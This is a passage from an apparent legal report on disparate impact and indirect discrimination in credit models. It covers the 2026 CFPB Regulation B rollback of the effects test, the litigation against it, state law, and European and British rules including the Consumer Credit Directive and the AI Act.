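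This ruling does not settle what happens when a model sets the price. The extra charges in that case came from human discretion, and the court assumed the borrowers' allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the case could proceed. Borrowers have also found such cases hard to sustain. The same district court later decertified a class of Black borrowers with a similar complaint against another lender, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *U.S. District Court Sides With Lender in Disparate Impact Case* (2012). Coots and colleagues say nobody has yet litigated the issue for algorithmic pricing, although they expect courts to apply the same principles.

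A good reason to apply them is that every markup brings in money, so if extra income could justify a disparity, almost any price would pass step two. Lenders can reply that the Supreme Court has since said businesses must be free to make "profit-related decisions" and consider market factors. They could also present a surcharge on customers who don't bring in a rival's offer as a discount for those who do. The pattern of prices would be the same, and keeping a customer who might leave is an ordinary commercial aim. Gillis (2025) argues that the law governs price discrimination inadequately, and that the harms of such pricing include increased default risk and the perpetuation of existing inequality.

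### The limits in Inclusive Communities

The Supreme Court held five to four in *Inclusive Communities* that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it limited those claims. A statistical disparity alone is not enough, and under what the Court called a "robust causality requirement", the challenger must identify a policy that caused it. The trial court had relied partly on the Texas agency's approval of tax credits for 49.7% of the housing units proposed in areas that were less than 10% white, and for 37.4% of those proposed in areas that were at least 90% white. The Supreme Court said the case should be dismissed if the nonprofit that sued could not show that the agency's own policy had caused the disparity, for example because federal law left the agency little choice. It also held that a policy is unlawful only if it creates "artificial, arbitrary, and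 unnecessary barriers".

The Court set these limits partly because it was concerned about quotas. If businesses could be liable for a statistical gap alone, they might protect themselves by giving each group a fixed share, which would raise constitutional questions. The invented lender could equalize its approval rates at 90% by approving 200 high-band applicants from group B while denying every high-band applicant from group A. This would cost it 40,000 and would be disparate treatment. The Court told judges who find a violation to focus on ending the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral remedies.

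In 2019, a federal appeals court read the Supreme Court's limits as stricter than HUD's rule. The court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas-area apartment owners who refused to take part in a federal housing voucher program, because the complaint did not allege facts that would show robust causation (Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019). Williams (2018) argues that the robust causation standard is confusing and redundant and that the Supreme Court should abandon it. HUD's rule already required challengers to prove causation, so the new standard is redundant unless "robust" means something more.

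A stricter standard could end many lending cases at step one. The Court wrote that a robust causality requirement protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create", and a lender could argue that its classifier only reflects existing differences in income and debt. But the diploma rule in *Griggs* excluded Black workers largely because segregated schools had given them an inferior education, and Duke Power lost even though it did not run the schools. Since the majority relied heavily on *Griggs*, the better reading is that a lender causes a disparity when its rule denies loans based on existing differences. The lender can then try to justify the rule at step two.

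### Naming the practice in a model

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that challenged a police pay plan in general without identifying a specific practice within it. Mortgage borrowers have met this requirement by challenging only the discretionary part of a loan's price. In *Chavers v. Option One Mortgage Corporation*, the court distinguished discretionary charges from the lender's overall pricing process. Isolating a specific practice is harder in a machine-learning model, which may have thousands of inputs.

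A challenger who names a single variable may be unable to prove that it causes the disparity. In the earlier shopping example, removing any one of the 25 products lowers the accuracy of guessing a customer's sex only from 85% to 84%. A model could disadvantage women through all 25 products together, even though testing each product separately would show almost no effect.

Challenging the whole model makes causation easier to prove, since the model produces every decision and an expert with access to it can measure the disparity directly. But it also makes the lender's defense easier, because the lender can justify the model by how well it predicts default overall, even if a few of its variables add little accuracy and a large disparity. The challenger would then have to propose the same model without those variables at step three.

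A lender chooses its cut-off separately from its risk estimates. If the invented lender lowered its cut-off from 20% to 10%, it would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, widening the gap from 20 points to 30 and reducing its profit. Its risk estimates would be as accurate as before, so their accuracy could not justify the stricter cut-off.

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, workers can challenge an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act has such a provision, but the same approach would suit a model whose inputs work only in combination. Treating the model as one practice would also be consistent with *City of Jackson*, because a classifier is a specific formula that the lender chose to adopt. If a lender estimates risk and then adds a margin, a borrower could challenge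 the margin alone, as the borrowers did with the discretionary charges in *Miller*.

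## Whether American law still reaches unequal effects

Mortgage borrowers can challenge a model for its unequal effects because the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*. That act does not cover credit cards or most car, student and business loans, so federal claims over unequal effects in those products have to rely on ECOA. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA forbids anything beyond disparate treatment. Regulation B indicated from 1977 that ECOA did, but since July 21, 2026, it has stated that ECOA does not.

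### The end of the effects test

The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and adopted it as proposed on April 22, 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the agency had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes disparate impact.

The old regulation stated that Congress intended the effects test to apply to a lender's judgment of who is creditworthy. The official commentary on the regulation set out the test and added that applicants could use it to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system. The CFPB deleted these passages and inserted a sentence stating that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if a lender intentionally uses it as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

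Suppose the lender in the previous section's factory closure example makes unsecured personal loans and refuses all middle-band applicants in South, although asking where they had worked would raise its profit and let it approve more of group B. Under the old regulation, a rejected applicant could have won by proposing that question as an alternative. Under the new one, the applicant must show that the lender used the district to disadvantage group B. If the lender used it because addresses were already in its files, it has not broken the regulation.

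The April rule does not apply to many car dealers. When Congress gave the CFPB responsibility for ECOA in 2010, it left the Federal Reserve to write the regulations for those dealers, and the rule did not amend the Federal Reserve's separate version of Regulation B.

The CFPB estimates that its own version applies to about 12,000 depository institutions, such as banks and credit unions, and 482,000 other lenders. It expects these lenders to spend less on testing and auditing their models, and to experiment more with automated underwriting and new sources of data. It concedes that some consumers will lose a legal remedy and may be more likely to be denied credit or to pay more for it, but expects this harm to be limited because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply.

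A consumer group objected that lenders could not save money on testing if other laws still required them to test. The CFPB replied that some savings, such as cheaper examinations, do not depend on those laws. The objection is right about mortgage lenders, who still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Credit card lenders in states without a similar law can save more, but their customers lose more protection.

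### Discouraging people from applying

ECOA protects applicants, so a lender could evade it by discouraging people from applying. The CFPB gives the example of a sign offering credit only to people under 65. In 1975 the Federal Reserve banned lenders from discouraging applications, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the ban in a case against the mortgage lender Townstone. The 2026 rule keeps the ban but narrows it in three ways.

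| | Before July 21, 2026 | Since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Statements, and "acts or practices" under the commentary | Spoken or written words and visual images |
| Standard | The conduct would discourage a reasonable person from applying, on a prohibited basis | The lender knows or should know that a reasonable person would expect a denial or worse terms because of a protected characteristic |
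| Encouraging one group to apply | Could count as discouraging others | Does not count as discouraging people who were not the intended recipients |

A lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise therefore no longer counts as discouragement. The new commentary also lists statements that lenders may make, including support for local law enforcement and advice to check a neighborhood's crime statistics before buying a home. Commenters told the CFPB that these examples closely resemble what Townstone had said.

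The commentary still forbids statements to the general public that express a discriminatory preference. State attorneys general and consumer groups warned that a lender could now put up a sign reading "Whites encouraged to apply" and claim that it was addressing only white customers. That probably overstates the change, since anyone can read a sign on a building. Online advertising is a more serious problem because a lender can show an offer to one group without the others knowing it exists.

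Approval rates do not reveal this kind of exclusion. Suppose the invented lender stops advertising in South, and half the people there who would have applied never do. It loses 100 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. If each group has the same mix of risk bands in both districts, the lender still approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. But it makes 810 loans to group A instead of 900, and 420 to group B instead of 700. If these were mortgages, the federal disclosure data would show no increase in denials, because lenders do not report people who never apply.

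The CFPB acknowledges that some consumers may not hear about every lender's products, and that elderly, minority and low-income customers rely more on branches. It argues that these customers also benefit because lenders may now encourage applications from any group. The old commentary already allowed lenders to encourage applications from traditionally disadvantaged groups, so this gain is small. The Community Reinvestment Act still limits banks' choices, but not those of independent mortgage companies.

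### The federal retreat

The rule carries out a government-wide policy. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump committed the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can tell agencies which cases to pursue and which regulations to reconsider, but cannot repeal a statute.

In 2025, the OCC and the FDIC told their examiners to stop looking for unequal effects. That December, the Justice Department repealed its regulations on unequal effects in programs that receive federal money. In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article for consumer lawyers by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

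Repealing HUD's regulation would not end disparate impact claims against mortgage lenders, because the Supreme Court based its decision on the Fair Housing Act itself. But without HUD's account of what each side must prove, courts would have to work out more of the details themselves.

Regulators will also have less information. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB cut back a separate rule that requires lenders to report data on small-business loans. It removed prices and reasons for denial from the data, stopped dividing racial and ethnic groups into subgroups, and excluded agricultural loans and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells part of its future revenue for cash now. Without prices, regulators cannot use the data to tell whether minority-owned businesses pay more for the same loan.

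The retreat also affects which cases reach the Justice Department. ECOA requires financial regulators to refer a case to the department when they have reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination. Regulators who no longer regard an unjustified disparity as discrimination have no reason to refer a case based on one.

### The argument from the text of ECOA

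The CFPB argues that it had no choice, because ECOA itself does not cover unequal effects. Its argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A statute against discrimination covers unequal effects only if its text, or closely connected text, refers to effects or clearly presupposes liability for them.
2. ECOA forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which does not refer to effects.
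3. No other part of ECOA refers to effects or presupposes liability for them.
4. Committee reports and long practice cannot make up for the missing text.
5. ECOA therefore prohibits only disparate treatment.

The argument starts from a comparison with other laws. Title VII, the employment law in *Griggs*, forbids employers to limit workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them because of race. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to what happens to the victim. The federal law on age discrimination in employment has this kind of wording in one provision but not in another. In *City of Jackson*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the provision with this wording, and most of the justices agreed that the other provision did not support them.

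In *Inclusive Communities*, however, the Court held that a law with effects wording must cover disparate impact if that fits the law's purpose, but it did not rule out disparate impact under laws without such wording. It also held that the Fair Housing Act's section on lending covers disparate impact, even though that section has no effects wording. This is a strong argument against the CFPB's position, because the section forbids discrimination in loans in much the same terms as ECOA does.

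The CFPB answers that the surrounding text supports reading the Fair Housing Act's lending section to cover unequal effects. The section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected characteristics. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not treating anyone differently by race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the act covered unequal effects. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as scoring an applicant's age.

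The two laws do differ here, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote the lending section. The exemption is therefore evidence of how a later Congress understood the section, and the CFPB gives little weight to such evidence when it supports disparate impact under ECOA.

### What "on the basis of" means

Consumer groups argue that the phrase "on the basis of" covers unequal effects. The Supreme Court used it in *Griggs* to describe discrimination under Title VII, and Congress chose it for ECOA three years later. The CFPB replies that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in *Griggs* without distinguishing between them. It also cites *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), where the Court held that a ban on discrimination "on ground of" race in federally funded programs does not cover unequal effects.

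The phrase probably does not settle the question. Title VII's provision on unequal effects also contains the words "because of", so a reference to the reason for an action does not rule out liability for its effects. The CFPB's case depends much more on the absence of other wording.

ECOA's section on punitive damages might support liability for unequal effects. It requires courts to consider how far a lender's failure to comply was intentional, and consumer groups argue that this would make no sense if every violation required intent. The CFPB answers that the section may distinguish between degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness. A better answer, which the CFPB did not give, is that ECOA also requires lenders to notify rejected applicants and give them reasons. A lender can fail to do that by accident, so the section has a use even if discrimination itself requires intent.

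### The 1976 reports and 50 years of practice

The clearest evidence that the law covers disparate impact comes from its drafters. In a 1976 report, the Senate committee told courts to use employment cases as a guide and allowed them to judge a lender by the results of its policies, not only by its motives. The CFPB agrees that this report and a similar House report support the effects test, but insists that Congress does not enact committee reports.

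According to the CFPB's own history of the act, Congress reenacted ECOA in its entirety in 1976, when it added race and other characteristics. The 1976 reports therefore explain a text on which Congress was then voting. This undermines a further argument by some of the rule's supporters, that a 1976 report could not explain the ban on discrimination because Congress had already written it in 1974. There is also some evidence from 1974, when Congress was considering defining discrimination as "any invidious distinction". A witness warned that "invidious" might imply a need to prove intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition.

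Regulation B included the effects test from 1977 to 2026, under presidents of both parties. NCLC notes that in 1994 the Justice Department and other federal agencies jointly stated that ECOA covers disparate impact. Opponents of the rule also told the CFPB that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Congress rejects bills for many reasons, so these rejections are weaker evidence than the committee reports.

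Court decisions favor allowing disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but they provide weaker support than their number suggests. Two federal appeals courts found that ECOA allows such claims, in 1982 and 1987, and the Supreme Court later vacated the 1987 decision on other grounds. Two more assumed it without deciding. The CFPB points out that none of the four analyzed the text closely. ECOA also lacks the agreement among appeals courts that the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*, a Fair Housing Act case. When Congress amended that act in 1988, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted disparate impact.

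A judge who looks mainly at the text could therefore accept the CFPB's reading, while one who gives weight to the 1976 reports would probably reject it. Even the textual case is uncertain because of the treatment of the Fair Housing Act's lending section. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm note, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

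### The fear of racial balancing

The CFPB also argues that the effects test defeats ECOA's purpose. A lender that fears liability for a disparity has to examine its results by race, and may then change its policies to reduce the disparity. The agency regards this as a form of racial balancing and says it raises doubts under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by government. The clause does not bind private lenders, so the objection is that the government would be pushing them to do what it could not do itself.

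Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this. They added that credit differs from university admissions, where admitting one applicant means rejecting another. A lender that finds a better way to assess people in South can approve more of group B without refusing anyone in group A.

How serious the problem is depends on what the lender changes. No version of the effects test requires a lender to apply different cut-offs to different groups, which would be disparate treatment. If the invented lender replaced the district with a question about past employment, it would apply the same rule to every applicant, but a critic can still object that it looked for the new rule because of race. Justice Scalia made this criticism of employment law in a 2009 case, and the CFPB quotes it. But the Supreme Court has since continued to allow disparate impact claims, with limits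 to discourage quotas, so the constitutional concern alone does not show that ECOA excludes them.

### Why the courts have the last word

Until 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. The CFPB cites the decision as a reason to correct its regulation, but the decision also means that no court has to accept the correction. A borrower can still sue under ECOA for an unequal effect and argue that the CFPB has misread the act. The old regulation would not bind a court either, although judges may give some weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the law passed and kept for decades.

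The change to the discouragement rule is easier to defend in court. ECOA mentions discouraging people who have not yet applied only in a later provision on referring cases to the Justice Department. The ban on discouragement rests mainly on the regulator's power to make "adjustments and exceptions" that it judges necessary or proper to carry out the act. Since Congress gave the agency this discretion, a court would mainly consider whether the CFPB stayed within its authority and adequately explained the change.

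ECOA protects a lender that acted in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. It is uncertain how far this protects lenders that rely on the new rule, because the rule does not direct them to use any particular model. A borrower could argue that a lender does not act "in conformity" with a rule merely by doing something the rule does not forbid. Borrowers have five years to sue under ECOA, so a borrower denied a loan in 2026 could sue under a different administration and after a ruling by a higher court.

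### The two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the California advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that help lenders comply with fair lending law, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington on May 27, 2026. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, describes their claims in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, which may help the case. Plaintiffs in federal court must show that they have suffered a concrete injury, and the CFPB itself predicted that lenders would spend less on testing.

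The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB did not properly weigh the rule's costs and benefits, and that the agency failed to consult small businesses as the law requires. They also claim that Russell Vought, the acting director who signed the rule, had no authority to do so. In their view, the law on temporary appointments did not allow the president to install Vought after removing the previous director, because that director had been able to serve.

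These claims would lead to different results. If the court held that ECOA covers disparate impact, the CFPB could not simply issue the rule again. A ruling that Vought lacked authority, or that the agency skipped a required step, would restore the old regulation without settling what the act means. The CFPB also wrote the rule's parts to stand separately, so a court could strike down the change on disparate impact and keep the one on discouragement.

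The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, *National Urban League v. CFPB*, in the federal district court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The suit challenges the same changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, according to the center's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

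The choice of court may matter. The federal appeals court in Washington is one of the two that assumed without deciding that ECOA covers disparate impact, and in doing so it noted that the act has no wording about effects. The Massachusetts district court allowed a disparate impact claim under ECOA to proceed in *Miller*, although that ruling does not bind other judges there. If the two cases led to conflicting appeals decisions, the Supreme Court would have a reason to settle the question.

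The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to NCLC, and the rule took effect in July. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expected the litigation to last months, if not years. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing when the National Urban League sued.

### State law

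The CFPB's rule does not change state law. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and these laws may protect more groups than ECOA does. Not all of them cover unequal effects. In some states a regulation or court decision establishes that the law does, and in others the question is open. State courts interpret their own statutes and do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

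ECOA overrides state laws on credit discrimination only where they are inconsistent with the act, and the CFPB may not declare a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants more protection. Executive Order 14281 nevertheless directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules or whether those rules violate the Constitution. A court could find the rules unconstitutional even where ECOA does not override them.

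Several states have strengthened or restated their rules as the federal government has withdrawn. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law. New Jersey adopted a regulation on December 15, 2025, that sets out how disparate impact claims, including those about credit, work under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has sued to challenge the regulation.

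Massachusetts has already challenged a lender's model over its unequal effects. In July 2025, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan lender. The state alleged that Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate of former students at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its models for unequal effects, and that until 2023 it had automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

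The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system for overseeing its models and testing them for fair lending problems. The settlement is a useful guide to what a state may investigate, but it is not a precedent. No court decided whether the college variable predicted repayment well enough to justify its effects, or whether Earnest could have replaced it with something better. A lender that fought such a case would have to answer both questions.

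### What a national lender still has to test

A lender's duties now depend on the kind of loan and where the borrower lives.

| Type of credit | Federal claim over unequal effects | State claim over unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, home equity and home improvement loans | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | In some states, under housing or credit laws |
| Credit cards, personal loans and student loans | Disputed, under ECOA | In some states |
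| Car loans | Disputed, under ECOA | In some states |
| Business loans not connected to a home | Disputed, under ECOA | In some states |

Mortgage lenders have to test for unequal effects in every state, but the Fair Housing Act does not protect every group that ECOA does. If a mortgage model disadvantages older borrowers without using age, the only federal claim is the disputed one under ECOA. If it disadvantages disabled borrowers or families with children, the Fair Housing Act applies.

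For other loans, a lender could in theory test only in states that recognize disparate impact. This saves little work if the lender uses the same model everywhere, because it has to study that model anyway. If the invented lender found in New Jersey that its district variable was unnecessarily excluding people from group B, it would know the variable might be doing the same elsewhere. It could keep using the variable in other states, but borrowers there might later persuade a court that ECOA prohibits this. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would probably keep their compliance programs much as they are, since states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

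Every lender must also still check for disparate treatment, including intentional proxies and loan officers who make exceptions for one group but not another. Statistics remain relevant, since lenders asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone cannot prove disparate treatment and the agency left that question to the courts. Marketing also remains open to scrutiny despite the narrower federal ban on discouragement. NCLC argues that people can still challenge a mortgage lender's choice of branches and advertising under the Fair Housing Act, and that older civil rights laws cover intentional exclusion by race in other kinds of lending.

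Outside the mortgage market, testing usually depends on estimates of applicants' race. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue to make these estimates. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the state and housing laws that still require testing. The new rule does not forbid lenders from estimating race.

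## What European and British law requires of lenders

European and British legislators have explicitly included unequal effects in the definition of discrimination, while American lawyers still dispute whether ECOA covers them. European and British law is less clear about which characteristics it protects when someone applies for credit, how large a disadvantage has to be to count, and how much profit a lender must give up to reduce it.

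### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share such a characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010 define both terms in nearly the same way.

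The two concepts resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact, but a European claimant can sometimes prove direct discrimination without proving intent, even when the decision used a proxy for a protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of pension age swim free. The state pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help people with low incomes. Under this ruling, using a variable that divides people exactly as sex does is treated as using sex itself, whatever the reason for choosing it.

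Most proxies are less exact. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, saying that residents tampered with them. Elsewhere, it put them at about eye level. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination. A lender that marked down a whole district because of who lives there would face the same analysis.

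Accurate statistics are generally no defense to direct discrimination. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if actuarial data supported the difference, but the Court of Justice struck down that exception in *Test-Achats* (2011).

### Justifying a disadvantage

A lender accused of indirect discrimination must show that its rule is proportionate. The rule must have a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim, so it fails if a less harmful rule would work as well. British courts also weigh the harm to the people affected against the importance of the aim.

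In Europe and Britain, once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that its rule was necessary. Under the American three-step test, the challenger has to prove that a better alternative exists.

In the earlier invented example of a factory closure, the lender refused 380 middle-band applicants in South, 320 of them from group B. Lending to them would have cost it 7,600. If the lender could have asked applicants where they had worked, a European court would probably find the refusals unnecessary. If it could not have asked, a court would have to weigh that cost against the refusals, including those of 296 people who would have repaid. The law provides no formula for doing so. British courts have held that an employer cannot justify discrimination merely by the cost of avoiding it, but lenders can argue that avoiding bad loans is the whole purpose of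 a credit assessment.

A general reference to risk may not be enough to justify a practice that puts foreign customers at a disadvantage. The European e-Justice Portal describes a Finnish case in which S-Bank refused to accept an Estonian customer's passport and demanded identification issued in Finland. The bank argued that foreign customers posed a greater risk of money laundering, but Finland's equality board found indirect discrimination.

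### How large a disadvantage must be

Neither EU nor British law sets a minimum gap between groups. *Seymour-Smith* shows the difficulty. The case was a challenge to a British rule that workers needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that the difference did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. In 2000, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap had persisted long enough to count, but upheld the rule as justified.

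Legislators have since replaced the "considerably smaller" percentage test with a "particular disadvantage" test, which also sets no numerical threshold. The gap between the invented lender's approval rates of 90% and 70% is more than twice the gap in *Seymour-Smith*, so a court would probably require the lender to justify it.

British law makes it easier to challenge an opaque model. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that older and minority ethnic candidates failed more often, though nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage but did not have to explain why it did. Someone challenging a credit classifier could therefore rely on its results without working out which variables produced them. An employer or lender can still try to justify the disadvantage.

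### Which characteristics the law protects

EU equality directives prohibit race and sex discrimination in services, including credit, but the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to work. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending that protection to services, but governments had not agreed by 2025. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive fills much of the gap for consumer loans, and many national laws already go further than the equality directives.

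| Characteristic | EU equality directives | Consumer Credit Directive | Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin, sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion, disability, sexual orientation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | Adults only, with an exception for risk assessment |
| Nationality | No | Yes, for legal residents of the EU | Yes, as part of race |
| Language | No | Yes | Not in itself |
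| Place of residence | No | Yes, for legal residents of the EU | No |

An exception in British law lets a lender use age to assess risk if the information is relevant and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. Unlike an American lender, a British one may therefore count old age against an applicant if good data support it. The Equality Act's rules on services, unlike ECOA, do not cover marital status.

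### The Finnish lender

A Finnish case tested how far a lender may judge people by statistics about the groups they belong to. In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. Its scoring method gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

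Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled in March 2018 that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, a network of equality bodies, lists the grounds as gender, age, language, place of residence and their combined effect. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce its order. In a summary published by Equinet (2018), the Ombudsman stressed that the company had not assessed the applicant's own solvency.

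The ruling faults the company for using protected characteristics as inputs and for judging the man entirely by other people's records. These two objections have different consequences for other lenders.

The invented lender illustrates the second objection. Suppose that after the factory closes, the lender knows only each applicant's group and district, and that high-band applicants still default at 40%. Group B applicants in South would default at an average rate of 22.3%, just above the 20% cut-off, so the lender would refuse all 800 of them and approve everyone else. But 240 of the 800 belong in the low band and default at only 5%. By ignoring their finances, the lender would treat these 240 unfairly and give up 36,000 in profit.

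Using information about the individual applicant solves that problem, but every scorecard still predicts one person's behavior from the behavior of others. The tribunal probably meant that a lender must base its prediction on facts about the applicant's own finances, since a ban on all inference from other people's behavior would prevent lenders from using any scoring model.

The case is harder when a lender has those facts and finds that adding sex makes its predictions slightly more accurate. The lender has assessed the individual, so only the first objection applies. EU law still forbids it to score women and men differently, so it must use the less accurate model. The ruling gives less guidance on place of residence, which is not always a proxy for ethnic origin.

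### The Consumer Credit Directive

The Finnish tribunal relied on national law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, introduces common rules on assessing and treating consumers who apply for credit. According to a European Parliament summary, it covers buy-now-pay-later products and loans below €200, but not loans for buying property, which have a separate directive.

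*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) bans discrimination based on nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age, disability, language, social origin and property. Article 6 also lets lenders offer different conditions of access if "objective criteria" justify them. Lenders need this exception because they could hardly ignore an applicant's assets, but the article does not define the criteria or distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A lender could argue that good data on defaults are an objective reason to use age in a credit score, but it could not use that argument for sex or race, because the equality directives still apply.

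The directive also requires a thorough assessment of creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use information from social networks or sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. These rules would rule out a method like Svea Ekonomi's, which scored people without examining their finances.

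Lenders may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, which limits how they can reduce disparities. The directive does not specify whether the 60% chance of repaying among the invented lender's high-band applicants counts as "likely."

EU states had to pass laws implementing the directive by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023) noted. France implemented it by ordinance in September 2025. A directive binds states, not private companies, so if a state misses the deadline, a rejected applicant cannot enforce the directive directly against a lender. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

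### A rejected applicant's right to an explanation

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's main credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Credit agencies had argued that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The ruling lets a rejected applicant assert rights under this law against the agency, which knows how the score works.

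In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but sending a complex formula is not. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides what the applicant may see.

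The Consumer Credit Directive adds a right for applicants to have a person review an automated assessment and to give their own view of it. In the Finnish case, the data protection authority separately ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain its scoring logic to the man it had refused, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

An explanation helps only if people can use it. In *Credit where credit is due*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested whether participants could spot credit decisions that relied on wrong data or faulty logic. How a decision was explained affected how well they judged it, and the effect varied with the type of error. Even a good explanation of one refusal does not show how the lender treated other applicants.

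### Credit models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies before anyone complains. It classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Providers, which develop high-risk systems, and deployers, which use them, must meet detailed requirements, and a lender that builds and uses its own model counts as both.

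The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. A private lender's system already in use by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The invented lender could introduce a model in November 2027 and avoid the requirements for as long as it made no significant change to the design. Lenders regularly refit their models to new data, and it is unclear when refitting counts as a significant change.

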